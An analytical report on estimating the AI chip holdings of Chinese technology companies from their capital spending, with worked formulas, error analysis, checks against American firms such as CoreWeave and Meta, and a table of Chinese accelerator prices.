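# Estimating how many AI chips Chinese technology companies own from their capital spending

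## How capital spending is turned into a chip count

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Huawei sells a Chinese line called Ascend. Alibaba (e-commerce and cloud computing), Tencent (games and the messaging app WeChat) and ByteDance (the parent of TikTok) all buy accelerators in large numbers, but none of them publishes how many it owns. Analysts therefore estimate the number from the companies' spending, which is easier to find out. Alibaba and Tencent are listed and publish their accounts, while ByteDance is private and the public learns about its budgets through leaks and forecasts.

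A more direct method would be to count the chips that Nvidia, Huawei and others sold, then divide them among the buyers. The research organization Epoch AI does this for the large American companies. However, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) groups all the chips bought by mainland Chinese customers into one category, "China", and leaves a breakdown by customer, such as Tencent or ByteDance, to future work. That category accounted for just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

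The American companies don't reveal their chip spending either. But Nvidia regularly discloses what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and several analysts have estimated how much of that comes from each one, so Epoch AI needs spending figures mostly to check estimates it already has. An estimate for a single Chinese company has to rely much more on spending.

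### What capital expenditure covers

Capital expenditure (capex) is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as servers, data centers, land and offices. It excludes operating costs such as salaries and electricity. A note to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* defines the company's capex as spending on IT infrastructure (computer equipment, components and software), data centers, land use rights, office premises, and intellectual property other than media content. The total was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 and 76.8 billion in 2024, with no separate line for accelerators or AI.

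These items can move independently. Tencent's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 6.6 billion yuan of new land use rights (long leases, the usual way for a company to acquire land in China) in 2024 and only 0.1 billion in 2025. Land spending therefore fell from an amount equivalent to almost 9% of capex to nearly zero, which could change the fraction left for chips even if Tencent's demand for them stayed the same.

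Differences between companies are probably larger. Epoch AI points out that a large minority of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure, while Oracle leases its buildings and puts the "vast majority" of its capex into equipment. So a fraction measured at one company can't simply be applied to another.

Capex is also a guide only to a company's holdings, meaning the accelerators it owns. Companies usually pay for rented compute, which runs on accelerators that belong to someone else, as an operating cost or a lease. Tencent's accounts, for instance, list leased computer equipment separately from owned equipment, with 3.7 billion yuan of depreciation on the leased part in 2025. A company may also own chips that others use. In its third-quarter results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), Tencent reported giving more of its computing power to cloud customers,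 including those who rent GPUs. Those chips still count as Tencent's holdings if Tencent owns them.

### The formula

The calculation has two steps:

accelerators bought = capex × chip share ÷ price per accelerator

H100e bought = accelerators bought × H100e per accelerator

The chip share is the fraction of total capex spent on accelerators. H100e stands for H100-equivalent, a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. One H100e is the peak speed at which an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023 and 2024, performs calculations on 8-bit numbers.

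Since none of the three Chinese companies publishes a chip share, it helps to split it into fractions that an analyst can estimate from different evidence:

chip share = (data center spending ÷ capex) × (AI server spending ÷ data center spending) × (accelerator cost ÷ AI server cost)

The first fraction removes spending on offices, land for offices and patents, leaving data center spending, which here means the building and everything in it. The next fraction removes the shell, the power and cooling systems, the network between machines, and the ordinary servers that run websites and databases, leaving spending on AI servers. Each AI server holds several accelerators along with general-purpose processors, memory, storage and a chassis, and the last fraction removes the cost of those other parts.

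### An invented example

Suppose a company spends 100 billion yuan in a year. It spends 80 billion of that on data centers, including 50 billion on AI servers, of which 40 billion goes to accelerators. The chip share is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.8, or 40%. If a bare accelerator costs 100,000 yuan, the company bought 400,000 of them. If each has 0.15 times the speed of an H100, they add up to 60,000 H100e.

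The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Assumption | Accelerators bought | H100e bought |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Capex of 90 or 110 billion yuan | 360,000 or 440,000 | 54,000 or 66,000 |
| Chip share of 30% or 50% | 300,000 or 500,000 | 45,000 or 75,000 |
| Price of 150,000 or 80,000 yuan | 267,000 or 500,000 | 40,000 or 75,000 |
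| 0.3 or 1 H100e per chip, same price | 400,000 | 120,000 or 400,000 |
| 1 H100e per chip at 200,000 yuan | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The formula only multiplies and divides, so raising either capex or the chip share by a tenth of its value raises the result by a tenth. The inputs that could plausibly be most wrong therefore matter most. A listed company's capex for a past year comes from its accounts and is unlikely to be far off. The chip share is much less certain (Epoch AI's figures for Microsoft and Meta imply that Nvidia products took about 30% of capex in 2024), and so is the price. These two inputs cause most of the error in the number of chips. For computing power, the type of chip can matter more than all the other inputs combined, since moving from 0.15 to 1 H100e per chip multiplies the answer almost sevenfold.

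That sevenfold jump somewhat overstates the gain, because faster chips generally cost more. The last row therefore doubles the price. The company then gets half as many chips as it would of the weak type, but more than three times the computing power, so a company's chip count can fall while its capacity rises sharply. A company that buys several types needs a separate calculation for each. If the hypothetical company splits its 40 billion yuan evenly between the weak chip at 100,000 yuan and the strong one at 200,000, it gets 200,000 weak chips and 100,000 strong ones. Together they are worth 130,000 H100e, of which the strong chips supply 100,000.

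The price and the chip share must also both refer to bare chips or both to whole servers. Some price quotes are for the bare chip, and others are for a whole server divided by the number of accelerators inside. In the example, 40 billion yuan of chips at 100,000 yuan each gives 400,000 accelerators, and so does 50 billion yuan of AI servers at 125,000 yuan per accelerator. Dividing the server spending by the bare-chip price gives 500,000, which is a quarter too many, and dividing the chip spending by the server price per accelerator gives 320,000, which is a fifth too few.

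Value-added tax can cause a similar but smaller error. Chinese companies can generally offset the tax on their purchases against the tax on their sales, so the recorded cost of a server normally excludes it, while a quoted price may include it. At a rate of 13%, dividing recorded spending by a price that includes the tax would lower the chip count by more than a tenth.

### How the errors combine

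Errors in the inputs multiply, even within the chip share, which is itself the product of three fractions. If the estimated share is 40%, the true share is about 55% if all three fractions were estimated 10% too low, and about 30% if all three were estimated 10% too high.

Suppose that the chip share, the price and the H100e per chip could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If all three errors shift the estimate in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and the true figure could be anything from 18,000 to 200,000 H100e instead of 60,000. If the errors are unrelated, some of them will cancel. The standard rule for independent errors (add the squares of their logarithms, then take the square root) gives a combined factor of about 2, which still leaves a wide range of roughly 30,000 to 120,000.

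Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation for its own ownership estimates. The simulation draws a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI then reports the median, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the range. It warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when one of them almost certainly owns more, because some of the uncertainty is common to both. This applies equally to estimates from capital spending. If an analyst has the wrong Chinese price for an accelerator, the counts for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are probably all wrong in the same direction. The ranking of the three may then be more reliable than any of the totals, provided they bought similar chips.

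### Strengths and limits of the H100-equivalent

Epoch AI rates a chip by dividing its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. ("Dense" means that the figure excludes speedups from skipping zeros.) For chips without 8-bit support, it uses 16-bit speed instead. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

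H100e is a useful unit because raw chip counts are very misleading when the chips differ. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, had about 497,000 GPUs in service at the end of 2025, equal to about 781,000 H100e. The 400,000 chips in the invented example are equal to only 60,000 H100e, so CoreWeave's fleet has about 13 times the calculating speed with a similar number of chips. This matters especially in China, where companies have bought accelerators that Nvidia weakened to meet US export rules, such as the A800, H800 and H20, alongside chips from Huawei and others. The unit is also easy to apply, because it requires only the maker's specifications.

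H100e measures only peak calculating speed. A chip running a large model often has to wait for data from memory or neighboring chips, and H100e doesn't account for these delays. The think tank IFP calls Nvidia's H200 "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100", so the two have practically the same H100e, although the H200 is better for many jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference, the running of finished models, that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

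Chips may also not reach their rated speed in practice. Epoch AI gave this caution when it found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. A thousand H100e of Ascend chips and a thousand H100e of Nvidia chips are equal by definition, but they may not do the same amount of work.

### From yearly purchases to holdings

One year's capex is a flow, and the formula turns it into that year's purchases. Holdings are a stock:

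holdings at year-end = holdings at the start + accelerators received − accelerators retired or resold

An estimate of holdings thus needs several years of capex, each with its own chip share, price and mix of chips. If the invented company had received 50,000 accelerators in 2023 and 150,000 in 2024 before the 400,000 of 2025, and had since retired 20,000, it would own 580,000. Applying the 2025 price and chip share to the earlier years would make the estimate wrong, probably by a lot, because companies bought different chips then and spent a smaller part of their budgets on AI.

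The same arithmetic applies to Tencent. In its annual report, the original cost of "computer and other operating equipment" rose from 148.8 billion yuan at the start of 2025 to 231.4 billion at the end. Tencent added 87.5 billion yuan of equipment during the year, so it must have removed equipment that originally cost about 4.9 billion from its books. The removed equipment had a remaining book value of only 0.09 billion yuan, which suggests that most of it was old and that it included few recent accelerators. Retirements look like a minor correction for Tencent so far, though they will grow as its large purchases age. They can matter more for a small, old fleet. For example, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 GPUs from 2022 within a year.

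The original cost is the right figure for counting chips, because depreciation lowers a server's book value without reducing the number of accelerators in it. By the end of 2025, depreciation had brought the book value of Tencent's equipment down to 120.3 billion yuan. The original cost, 231.4 billion yuan, also gives a loose upper limit on what Tencent had paid for the accelerators it owned and had in service on that date. It should include all of that spending, but it also covers every other kind of computer equipment.

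A company can also own chips well before it uses them. Nvidia often delivers chips to a firm that assembles servers, the assembler delivers the servers to the buyer, and the buyer may need further weeks or months to install them. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs in total at the end of 2025, about 23,000 more than it had running. Estimates based on capital spending are meant to cover the total, including chips that are not yet running.

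### Four kinds of spending figure

"Capex" in a headline can mean at least four things, and the formula gives a different kind of answer with each.

According to Silicon UK's *Tencent Capex Triples As It Invests In AI*, Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Applying the formula to this planned spending estimates how many chips Alibaba might buy by the end of the period if it keeps to the plan. The total could be higher because the budget is a minimum. The estimate doesn't show how many chips Alibaba would have bought by any particular date before then.

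Reports of a spending plan that the company has not published are weaker evidence. The same article cites the broker Zheshang Securities, which expected ByteDance to spend 160 billion yuan in 2025, including 90 billion on computing power and the rest on infrastructure such as data centers. This split is useful because it removes some of the guesswork about the chip share. But it was an outsider's forecast, and "computing power" presumably covers whole servers and perhaps networking, so the 90 billion is better read as an upper limit on accelerator spending than as an estimate of it.

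The capex that Tencent reports each quarter counts assets added, whether or not Tencent has paid for them yet. It is the best starting point of the four, but a single year's figure can still mislead. Tencent's capex rose by only 3% between 2024 and 2025, while its additions of computer and other operating equipment more than doubled, from 41.6 billion yuan to 87.5 billion, which was more than its entire 2025 capex. Part of the 2024 capex was probably for equipment that Tencent put on its equipment books only in 2025. Over the two years combined, equipment additions were a more ordinary 83% of capex, which is a good reason to estimate holdings over several years at once.

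Cash paid is the money that left the company's bank account during the period. In the last quarter of 2025, Tencent reported capex of 19.6 billion yuan and capex payments of 22.4 billion, a difference of 2.8 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the difference was 16.3 billion, with capex of 81.4 billion and payments of 65.1 billion, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Tencent also made large prepayments that quarter to suppliers for computing power they had not yet delivered. It recorded these under operating cash flow, so they are not included in capex payments.

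## Testing the method on American companies that disclose more

For a few American companies, analysts have separate evidence about the spending and about the chips, so they can calculate what share of the spending would have to go to chips for the two to match.

### Microsoft and Meta

Epoch AI ran this check on Microsoft and Meta because both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing. It worked in both directions.

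Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft supplied 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta a little over 9%. The research firm Omdia's counts of chips bought in 2024 imply similar shares. Data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year, and these companies presumably buy few gaming cards, so Epoch AI divided the shares by 0.88. This gave Microsoft roughly 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue and Meta about 11%. Multiplying each share by that revenue gives each company's spending on Nvidia products, and dividing this spending by the company's capex gives the fraction of its capex that went to Nvidia. That fraction rose quickly through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024.

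Keeping Meta's share fixed at 11% for 2025 would mean that Nvidia's portion of Meta's capex fell, which would be odd when that spending was growing rapidly, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13% and left Microsoft's at 21%.

The opposite calculation starts from a company's capex, estimates how much of it went to Nvidia, and divides that amount by Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI's rough model gave shares of 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta in 2025, both about 15% below the adopted figures.

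An error of 15% would be very good for a Chinese company, but this test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The adopted figures are estimates, and Epoch AI had already adjusted Meta's to fit its capex. Other figures for Meta differ by more than 15%. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs (the Nvidia generation that includes the H100) that year, about 50% more than the 224,000 that Omdia counted, though it never confirmed that it carried out the plan. The test also compares only dollar amounts, and converting dollars into chips adds any error in the price.

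Both estimates were too low by almost the same proportion, so the ratio between the companies hardly changed. Microsoft bought about 1.6 times as much from Nvidia as Meta did, whichever way Epoch AI calculated it. This supports the idea that comparisons between companies can be more reliable than the totals.

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough calculation of the share of 2025 capex that went to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that $10 billion is about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the year, which implies a total of around $200 billion.

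| Company | Capex, 2025 | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue | Implied spending on Nvidia | Portion of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $110 billion | 21% | $42 billion | 38% |
| Meta | $72 billion | 13% | $26 billion | 36% |
| Google | about $90 billion | 9% | $18 billion | 20% |
| Oracle (year to November) | about $35 billion | 7–8% | $14–16 billion | 40–46% |

With the lower shares from the capex model, Microsoft's portion would be about 33% and Meta's about 31%. These percentages all cover more than chips, because Nvidia's data center revenue includes networking equipment and a little software. For accelerators alone, around 30% seems reasonable for Microsoft and Meta in 2025.

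### CoreWeave

CoreWeave, the GPU rental company, allows a fuller test because it has disclosed how many GPUs it runs. It had 53,000 at the end of 2023 and 250,000 at the end of 2024, most of them Hoppers, according to Epoch AI and CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. Epoch AI believes that virtually all of the 197,000 GPUs added in 2024 were H100s or H200s, which have nearly the same H100e value, so the mix of chips hardly affects this test.

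The spending comes from CoreWeave's *Prospectus* of March 2025, which offers several ways to measure it.

| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Per GPU added |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $8.70 billion | $44,200 |
| Increase in the original cost of all property and equipment | $9.28 billion | $47,100 |
| Increase in the original cost of technology equipment | $7.85 billion | $39,800 |

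The cash figure leaves out equipment that CoreWeave had received but not yet paid for, and those unpaid bills grew from $0.48 billion to $0.89 billion during the year. The $9.28 billion figure includes that equipment, but also assets still under construction. CoreWeave lists unfinished assets separately from technology equipment, so the $39,800 figure, which covers whole servers and networking, best matches a count of running GPUs.

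Server purchases appear in a company's cash flow statement, but it is easy to pick the wrong line. The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds* cited the company's "Technology and Infrastructure" item, $960.7 million for 2024, and noted that 250,000 GPUs must have cost far more. That item is an operating expense, so it includes the year's depreciation on the servers rather than their full purchase price.

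Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave paid $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU in 2025, when it was also buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A bare-chip price near $40,000 can't be right for 2024, because it would use up the entire $39,800 and leave nothing for the rest of the server or the network. At $30,000 per chip, accelerators would account for 68% of the cash capex and 75% of the technology equipment. At $25,000, they would account for 57% and 63%.

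The test can't determine which of these prices is right, because it only establishes that the price divided by the chip share was about $44,200. Many pairs of values give that ratio. An analyst who assumes too high a price and too high a chip share can still get the right number of chips, and correcting just one of the two mistakes would make the estimate worse.

Using one company's chip share to estimate another's GPU count can produce a large error. Applying the 30% share from Microsoft and Meta to CoreWeave's $8.7 billion in capital spending, at $30,000 per GPU, would have given 87,000 GPUs instead of 197,000.

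CoreWeave's chip share is so much higher partly because it does little besides AI, and partly because it leases its buildings. Rent counts as an operating cost, not capital spending. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reported that outside providers own all of CoreWeave's data centers. Of the assets that CoreWeave finished and put on its books in 2024, 94% by cost were technology equipment and 4% were data center equipment and improvements to leased buildings.

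CoreWeave's accounts show that it took on operating leases worth $2.2 billion in 2024, mainly for data centers. If it had bought the same space for that amount, its capex would have been about $10.9 billion, and the chip share of capex (at $30,000 per GPU) would have dropped from 68% to 54% for the same number of chips. Buying could well have cost more, since a lease pays for only part of a building's life.

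#### The effect of timing

The same calculation overestimates how many GPUs CoreWeave added in 2023. CoreWeave paid $2.94 billion for property and equipment that year, which would predict about 67,000 new GPUs at 2024's $44,200 per GPU. Epoch AI estimates that it added about 44,000 H100s, which works out to roughly $67,000 per GPU, about 50% more than in 2024. The likely reason is that $2.26 billion of CoreWeave's assets were still under construction at the end of the year, presumably including servers it had bought but not installed.

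Some of the missing 23,000 chips may have been in boxes or half-built clusters, which count as holdings. At the end of 2024, the company had $3.2 billion of assets under construction. If all of that were servers at $39,800 per GPU, it would represent another 80,000 GPUs. The true number was probably much lower, because some of the money was for fitting out data centers, but the company's holdings are still uncertain even though it discloses more than most.

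Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) contains a similar test on OpenAI, which rents its computing capacity. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at each year-end and divided it by the hourly price of an H100-equivalent (H100e). This gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, 6% below the 1.74 million that Epoch AI derived from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity. For the end of 2024, it gave 506,000, 32% above the power-based estimate of 384,000. Epoch AI considers the two methods reasonably consistent because their ranges overlap, but prefers the one based on power. The spending method requires an assumption about how spending grew within the year, which strongly affects the estimate for a fast-growing company.

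### Why Amazon, Google and Oracle need different chip shares

Amazon's spending on warehouses lowers the share of its capex that goes to chips. If AI data centers took all of a company's capex and accelerators were 39% of their cost, the chip share would be 39%. If a hypothetical 30% of the capex went to warehouses instead, the chip share would fall to about 27%. Amazon also designs its own accelerators, called Trainium, so its purchases from Nvidia are only part of the accelerators it buys.

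Google has no large warehouse business, but its own chips make its capex just as hard to interpret. The $18 billion in the table leaves out its TPU chips, on which it spent about $12–13 billion in 2025, judging by disclosures from Broadcom, which helps design and supply them. Without the TPUs, Google would seem to have bought much less AI hardware than Meta. Including them brings its total to about a third of capex, close to Meta's share.

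The largest error in a calculation for Google would come from the chip price. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, so it paid a little over $6,000 for each. Dividing the TPU spending by a GPU price of $30,000 would give about 420,000 chips, around a fifth of the number it received. Microsoft had higher capex than Google in 2025, but Epoch AI found that Google owned the most AI computing power at the end of the year because of its TPUs.

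In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Rasgon, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, calculates that the same capital would pay for nearly 19% more data center racks if they used custom chips from a supplier with a margin of around 50%, which is lower than Nvidia's. The gain is modest because chips are only part of a data center's cost.

Anthropic, which rents many Trainium chips and TPUs, is another reason for caution. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but OpenAI estimated in a memo that Anthropic's data center capacity was about three-quarters of its own. Epoch AI suggests that cheaper chips could explain part of the gap, along with growth late in the year or differences in accounting. OpenAI's estimate may also be biased, because Anthropic is a rival.

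Like CoreWeave, Oracle leases its buildings, and it starts paying for a data center only when the landlord delivers it. Its capex in the year to November 2025 was about half of Meta's, which on its own would imply that Oracle accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI raised this to 7–8%, mainly because so much of Oracle's capex goes to equipment. That would put chips at 40–46% of Oracle's capex, still well below CoreWeave's likely share. Oracle has said that other parts of its cloud business are growing too, so it presumably spends some of its capex on ordinary servers.

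Epoch AI checked the Oracle estimate against the company's largest project, a data center in Abilene, Texas, which had about 250,000 H100e installed by September. A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Oracle could plausibly have put about half of its purchases in its largest site, but a share somewhat above or below 7–8% would also have passed this check.

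Abilene also shows why a reported chip budget needs checking. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the site, or $100,000 each. Epoch AI notes that racks of GB200s typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking, so the chips should have cost about $20 billion. The larger sum may have covered a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Someone who divided the $40 billion by $50,000 per GPU would have estimated 800,000 GPUs, twice the reported number.

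### Where the money goes in an AI data center

Construction cost estimates offer another way to estimate the chip share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large American AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computer hardware accounts for $30 billion of this (68%), and the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, construction labor and land account for the other $14 billion. A Goldman Sachs projection has nearly the same split, according to the newsletter writer Anders Storm, with 67% for computing, 28% for data centers and 5% for power.

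To separate the accelerators from the rest of the hardware, there is an estimate by Bernstein that GPUs make up about 39% of the total. The blog Techflie (2025) reported it, along with an overall cost of $35 billion per gigawatt. Combining the three sources gives an approximate breakdown:

| Part of the data center | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 39% |
| Other server parts and networking | 29% |
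| Building, cooling, electrical equipment and land | 27% |
| Power supply | 5% |

The 29% comes from subtracting Bernstein's GPU share from Epoch AI's hardware share, so it could easily be off by several percentage points. Combining the percentages is safer than combining the dollar amounts, because "per gigawatt" can refer to the servers alone or to the whole site. Epoch AI's figure falls from $44 billion to about $30 billion when Epoch AI counts all the power the site uses.

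CoreWeave added 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024 for $8.7 billion, or $30 billion per gigawatt. This matches Epoch AI's figure for the cost of hardware alone. A close match is expected because CoreWeave leases its buildings, but the exact agreement is partly luck.

The breakdown is for an AI data center, while the chip share is a share of a company's whole capex. Storm says that about 75% of the largest American cloud companies' capex in 2026 is for AI. Multiplying that by the breakdown's 39% gives 29%, close to the 30% for Microsoft and Meta in 2024. This is only weak support, since the budgets Storm gives for individual companies don't add up to the total in the same passage.

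Hardware makes up a larger share of a data center's *annual* cost than of its capex, because servers wear out sooner than buildings. In its model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI calculates the annual cost by multiplying the cost of servers and networking by 0.24 and the cost of the facility by 0.13. Applying these factors to the $30 billion for servers and networking and the $14 billion for the facility raises hardware's share from 68% to 80%. Using 80% as the share of capex would overestimate the number of chips by almost a fifth.

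### Volume discounts

A large buyer usually pays less than the market's average price, so the average gives too few chips for the money. Epoch AI corrects for this with a short calculation. Suppose that most customers pay a full price P, and that hyperscalers get a discount d and buy a fraction h of the chips. The average price is then

h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P × (1 − hd)

A hyperscaler pays P × (1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips that a hyperscaler really gets for each one that the average price would imply:

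(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than smaller cloud companies do. Hyperscalers make up about half the market, so h is roughly 0.5. The factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03, for a 5% discount and 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, for a 10% discount. Epoch AI raises its chip counts for hyperscalers accordingly.

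The correction is smaller than the discount because the average price already includes the hyperscalers' discounted purchases. If they bought 80% of the chips, a 10% discount would raise the count by about 2%. If the analyst starts from the full price instead of the average, the count should be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − d), where d is the discount. For a 10% discount, that factor is 1.11.

### What carries over to China

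The discount formula should work for Chinese companies, but Epoch AI's inputs may not. A few large buyers could make up more than half of the Chinese market for a particular chip, which would shrink the correction. If a company paid extra because a chip was scarce, d would be negative and the factor would fall below 1. In either case, a difference of a few percent is small compared with the uncertainty in the Chinese price.

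CoreWeave's figure of $44,200 per GPU shouldn't be applied to Chinese companies, because it reflects the American price of one generation of chips at a company that rents its buildings. Prices, chip generations and building ownership can all differ in China.

The share of AI hardware spending that goes to accelerators is more useful. It is 57% in the combined breakdown (39 ÷ 68) and about 63–75% at CoreWeave, depending on the price of an H100. Any AI server also needs processors, memory and network connections, so the Chinese figure is unlikely to be wildly different, but it does depend on the chip's price. If a company paid half as much for its accelerators and the same for everything else, accelerators would fall from 57% to 40% of its hardware spending and from 39% to 24% of the cost of the whole data center. A company that buys cheap, weak chips should therefore spend a smaller share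 on chips than Microsoft, even if it builds the same kind of data center.

Where a Chinese company's own accounts are available, they are a better guide than American figures to the share of capex spent on buildings. In Tencent's accounts, equipment made up 83% of capex over 2024 and 2025. CoreWeave's figures can't be used to estimate how much of that equipment was for AI, because nearly everything CoreWeave buys is for AI, whereas Tencent also runs games, payments and a messaging service on ordinary servers. If half of Tencent's equipment spending were for AI (an assumption for illustration), and 57–75% of that paid for accelerators, accelerators would make up about 24–31% of its capex.

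The 30% share from Microsoft and Meta is a reasonable starting point for a company that builds its own data centers and is about as far into its AI expansion as they were in 2024. It would be too high for an earlier year, as it was for both companies in 2023. CoreWeave's share of up to 68% is better treated as a ceiling, because only a company that leased nearly all its buildings and bought little except AI servers would come close to it.

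The timing errors probably apply in full to Chinese companies too, since every buyer has a delay between paying for equipment and running it. Using planned spending adds another error. Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion of capital spending for the September quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). A chip count based on the forecast would have been at least a tenth too high for that quarter, even if the chip share of spending and the chip price were exactly right.

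## What Chinese buyers pay for an accelerator

Export rules keep changing which accelerators a Chinese company can buy, so one year's price may not be useful for the next. The table below dates each price and converts yuan to dollars approximately. "Grey market" refers to dealers selling chips that Nvidia is not allowed to export to China.

| Accelerator | Date of price | Bare chip | Eight-chip server | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
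|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 2023 | $25,000–35,000 | 2 million yuan ($280,000) | 1 | $25,000–35,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024–25 | $10,000–15,000 | – | 0.15 | $67,000–100,000 |
| Nvidia H200, planned test order | late 2025 | about $20,000 | – | 1 | about $20,000 |
| Nvidia H200, two cards for a university | October 2026 | 437,350 yuan ($64,000) | – | up to 1 | $64,000 or more |
| AMD MI308X, at the MI300X's price | 2024–25 | $10,000–15,000 | – | 0.66 (doubtful) | $15,000–23,000 |
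| Huawei Ascend 910B | reported 2025 | 120,000 yuan ($16,000) | – | 0.34 | $48,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | reported 2025 | about $26,000 | – | 0.77 | $34,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 2025 | 58,760 yuan ($8,500) | – | 0.26 | $33,000 |
| Nvidia A100, grey market | June 2026 | – | up to $82,000 | 0.32 | up to $33,000, with server |
| Nvidia B300, grey market | about December 2025 | – | 4 million yuan ($580,000) | 2.5 | $29,000, with server |
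| Nvidia B300, grey market | November 2026 | – | up to $3.4 million | 2.5 | up to $170,000, with server |

Most of the H100e values come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives the number of chips of each type and their combined H100e. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists a 16-bit speed for the B300 that is about 2.5 times the H100's.

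### How good the prices are

The H20 has the best-documented price. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of $12,000–15,000 per card in February 2024, and a later Reuters report in which analysts estimated that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s that year for over $12 billion. That is just over $12,000 each. Epoch AI assumes a price of $10,000–15,000 for 2024 and $10,000–13,000 for 2025.

The MI308X is AMD's weakened version of its MI300X for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's sales model has a price range only for the MI300X, with a midpoint of about $12,000. At that price the MI308X looks cheap per H100e, but its H100e value of 0.66 is probably too high. AMD designed the chip to comply with US export thresholds on processing performance. IFP calculates that the H100 and H200 exceed those thresholds almost tenfold, so a chip worth 0.66 H100e would exceed them about sixfold. If the MI308X's value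 is closer to the H20's 0.15, its price per H100e would be around $80,000. Correcting the value would hardly affect China's total, since ChinaTalk counts only 32,500 of these chips.

Huawei doesn't publish prices, so the $26,000 for the 910C comes from dividing its 16-bit speed by Blablová and Rahman's figure for its speed per dollar, which relies on a public estimate of the price. The chip's H100e value of 0.77 is also uncertain, because Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C and assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed. Blablová and Rahman also mention tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Using 0.6 instead of 0.77 would raise the price per H100e from $34,000 to $43,000.

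A newer Ascend doesn't necessarily count as more H100e than an older one. Huawei announced the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, with an 8-bit speed about half an H100's. The 950 would have to cost roughly $17,000 to match the 910C's price per H100e.

Epoch AI estimated the average price of the Siyuan 590, a chip from the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon, by dividing the company's revenue from data center products by the number of these chips it sold. The average rose from 46,560 yuan in 2024 to 58,760 in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance got a steep discount in 2024, when it probably bought about 80% of these chips and was taking a risk on an unproven product. The US ban on the H20 then brought Cambricon more customers. If that explanation is right, a dominant early buyer in China can get a much larger discount than the 5–10% that American hyperscalers get on Nvidia servers.

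Reports from September 2025 put the chip's market price at 60,000–80,000 yuan, slightly above Epoch AI's average of 58,760 yuan. Tax could account for the difference, because a company's revenue excludes value-added tax. Adding the 13% tax to the average gives about 66,000 yuan.

### From a server quote to a chip price

Chinese dealers often quote prices in yuan for a server with eight chips. Nvidia sells many of its data center chips on a board that connects eight of them, and most buyers need a working server more than loose chips. The quote normally covers the whole server, including network cards and power supplies, plus the assembler's profit. It usually leaves out the switches and cables that connect servers to each other.

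According to one parts-cost estimate that Epoch AI cites, a complete H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight GPUs inside it. The H800 is a close relative of the H100, so the same premium should roughly apply to the 2 million yuan quote:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 181,000 yuan, or about $25,000 per bare chip

If the quote included 13% value-added tax, the price without tax would be about 160,000 yuan, or $22,000. Dividing the whole quote by eight gives 250,000 yuan, or $35,000, per chip. An analyst who divided chip spending by 250,000 yuan would undercount the chips by 28%, or by 36% if the quote included tax.

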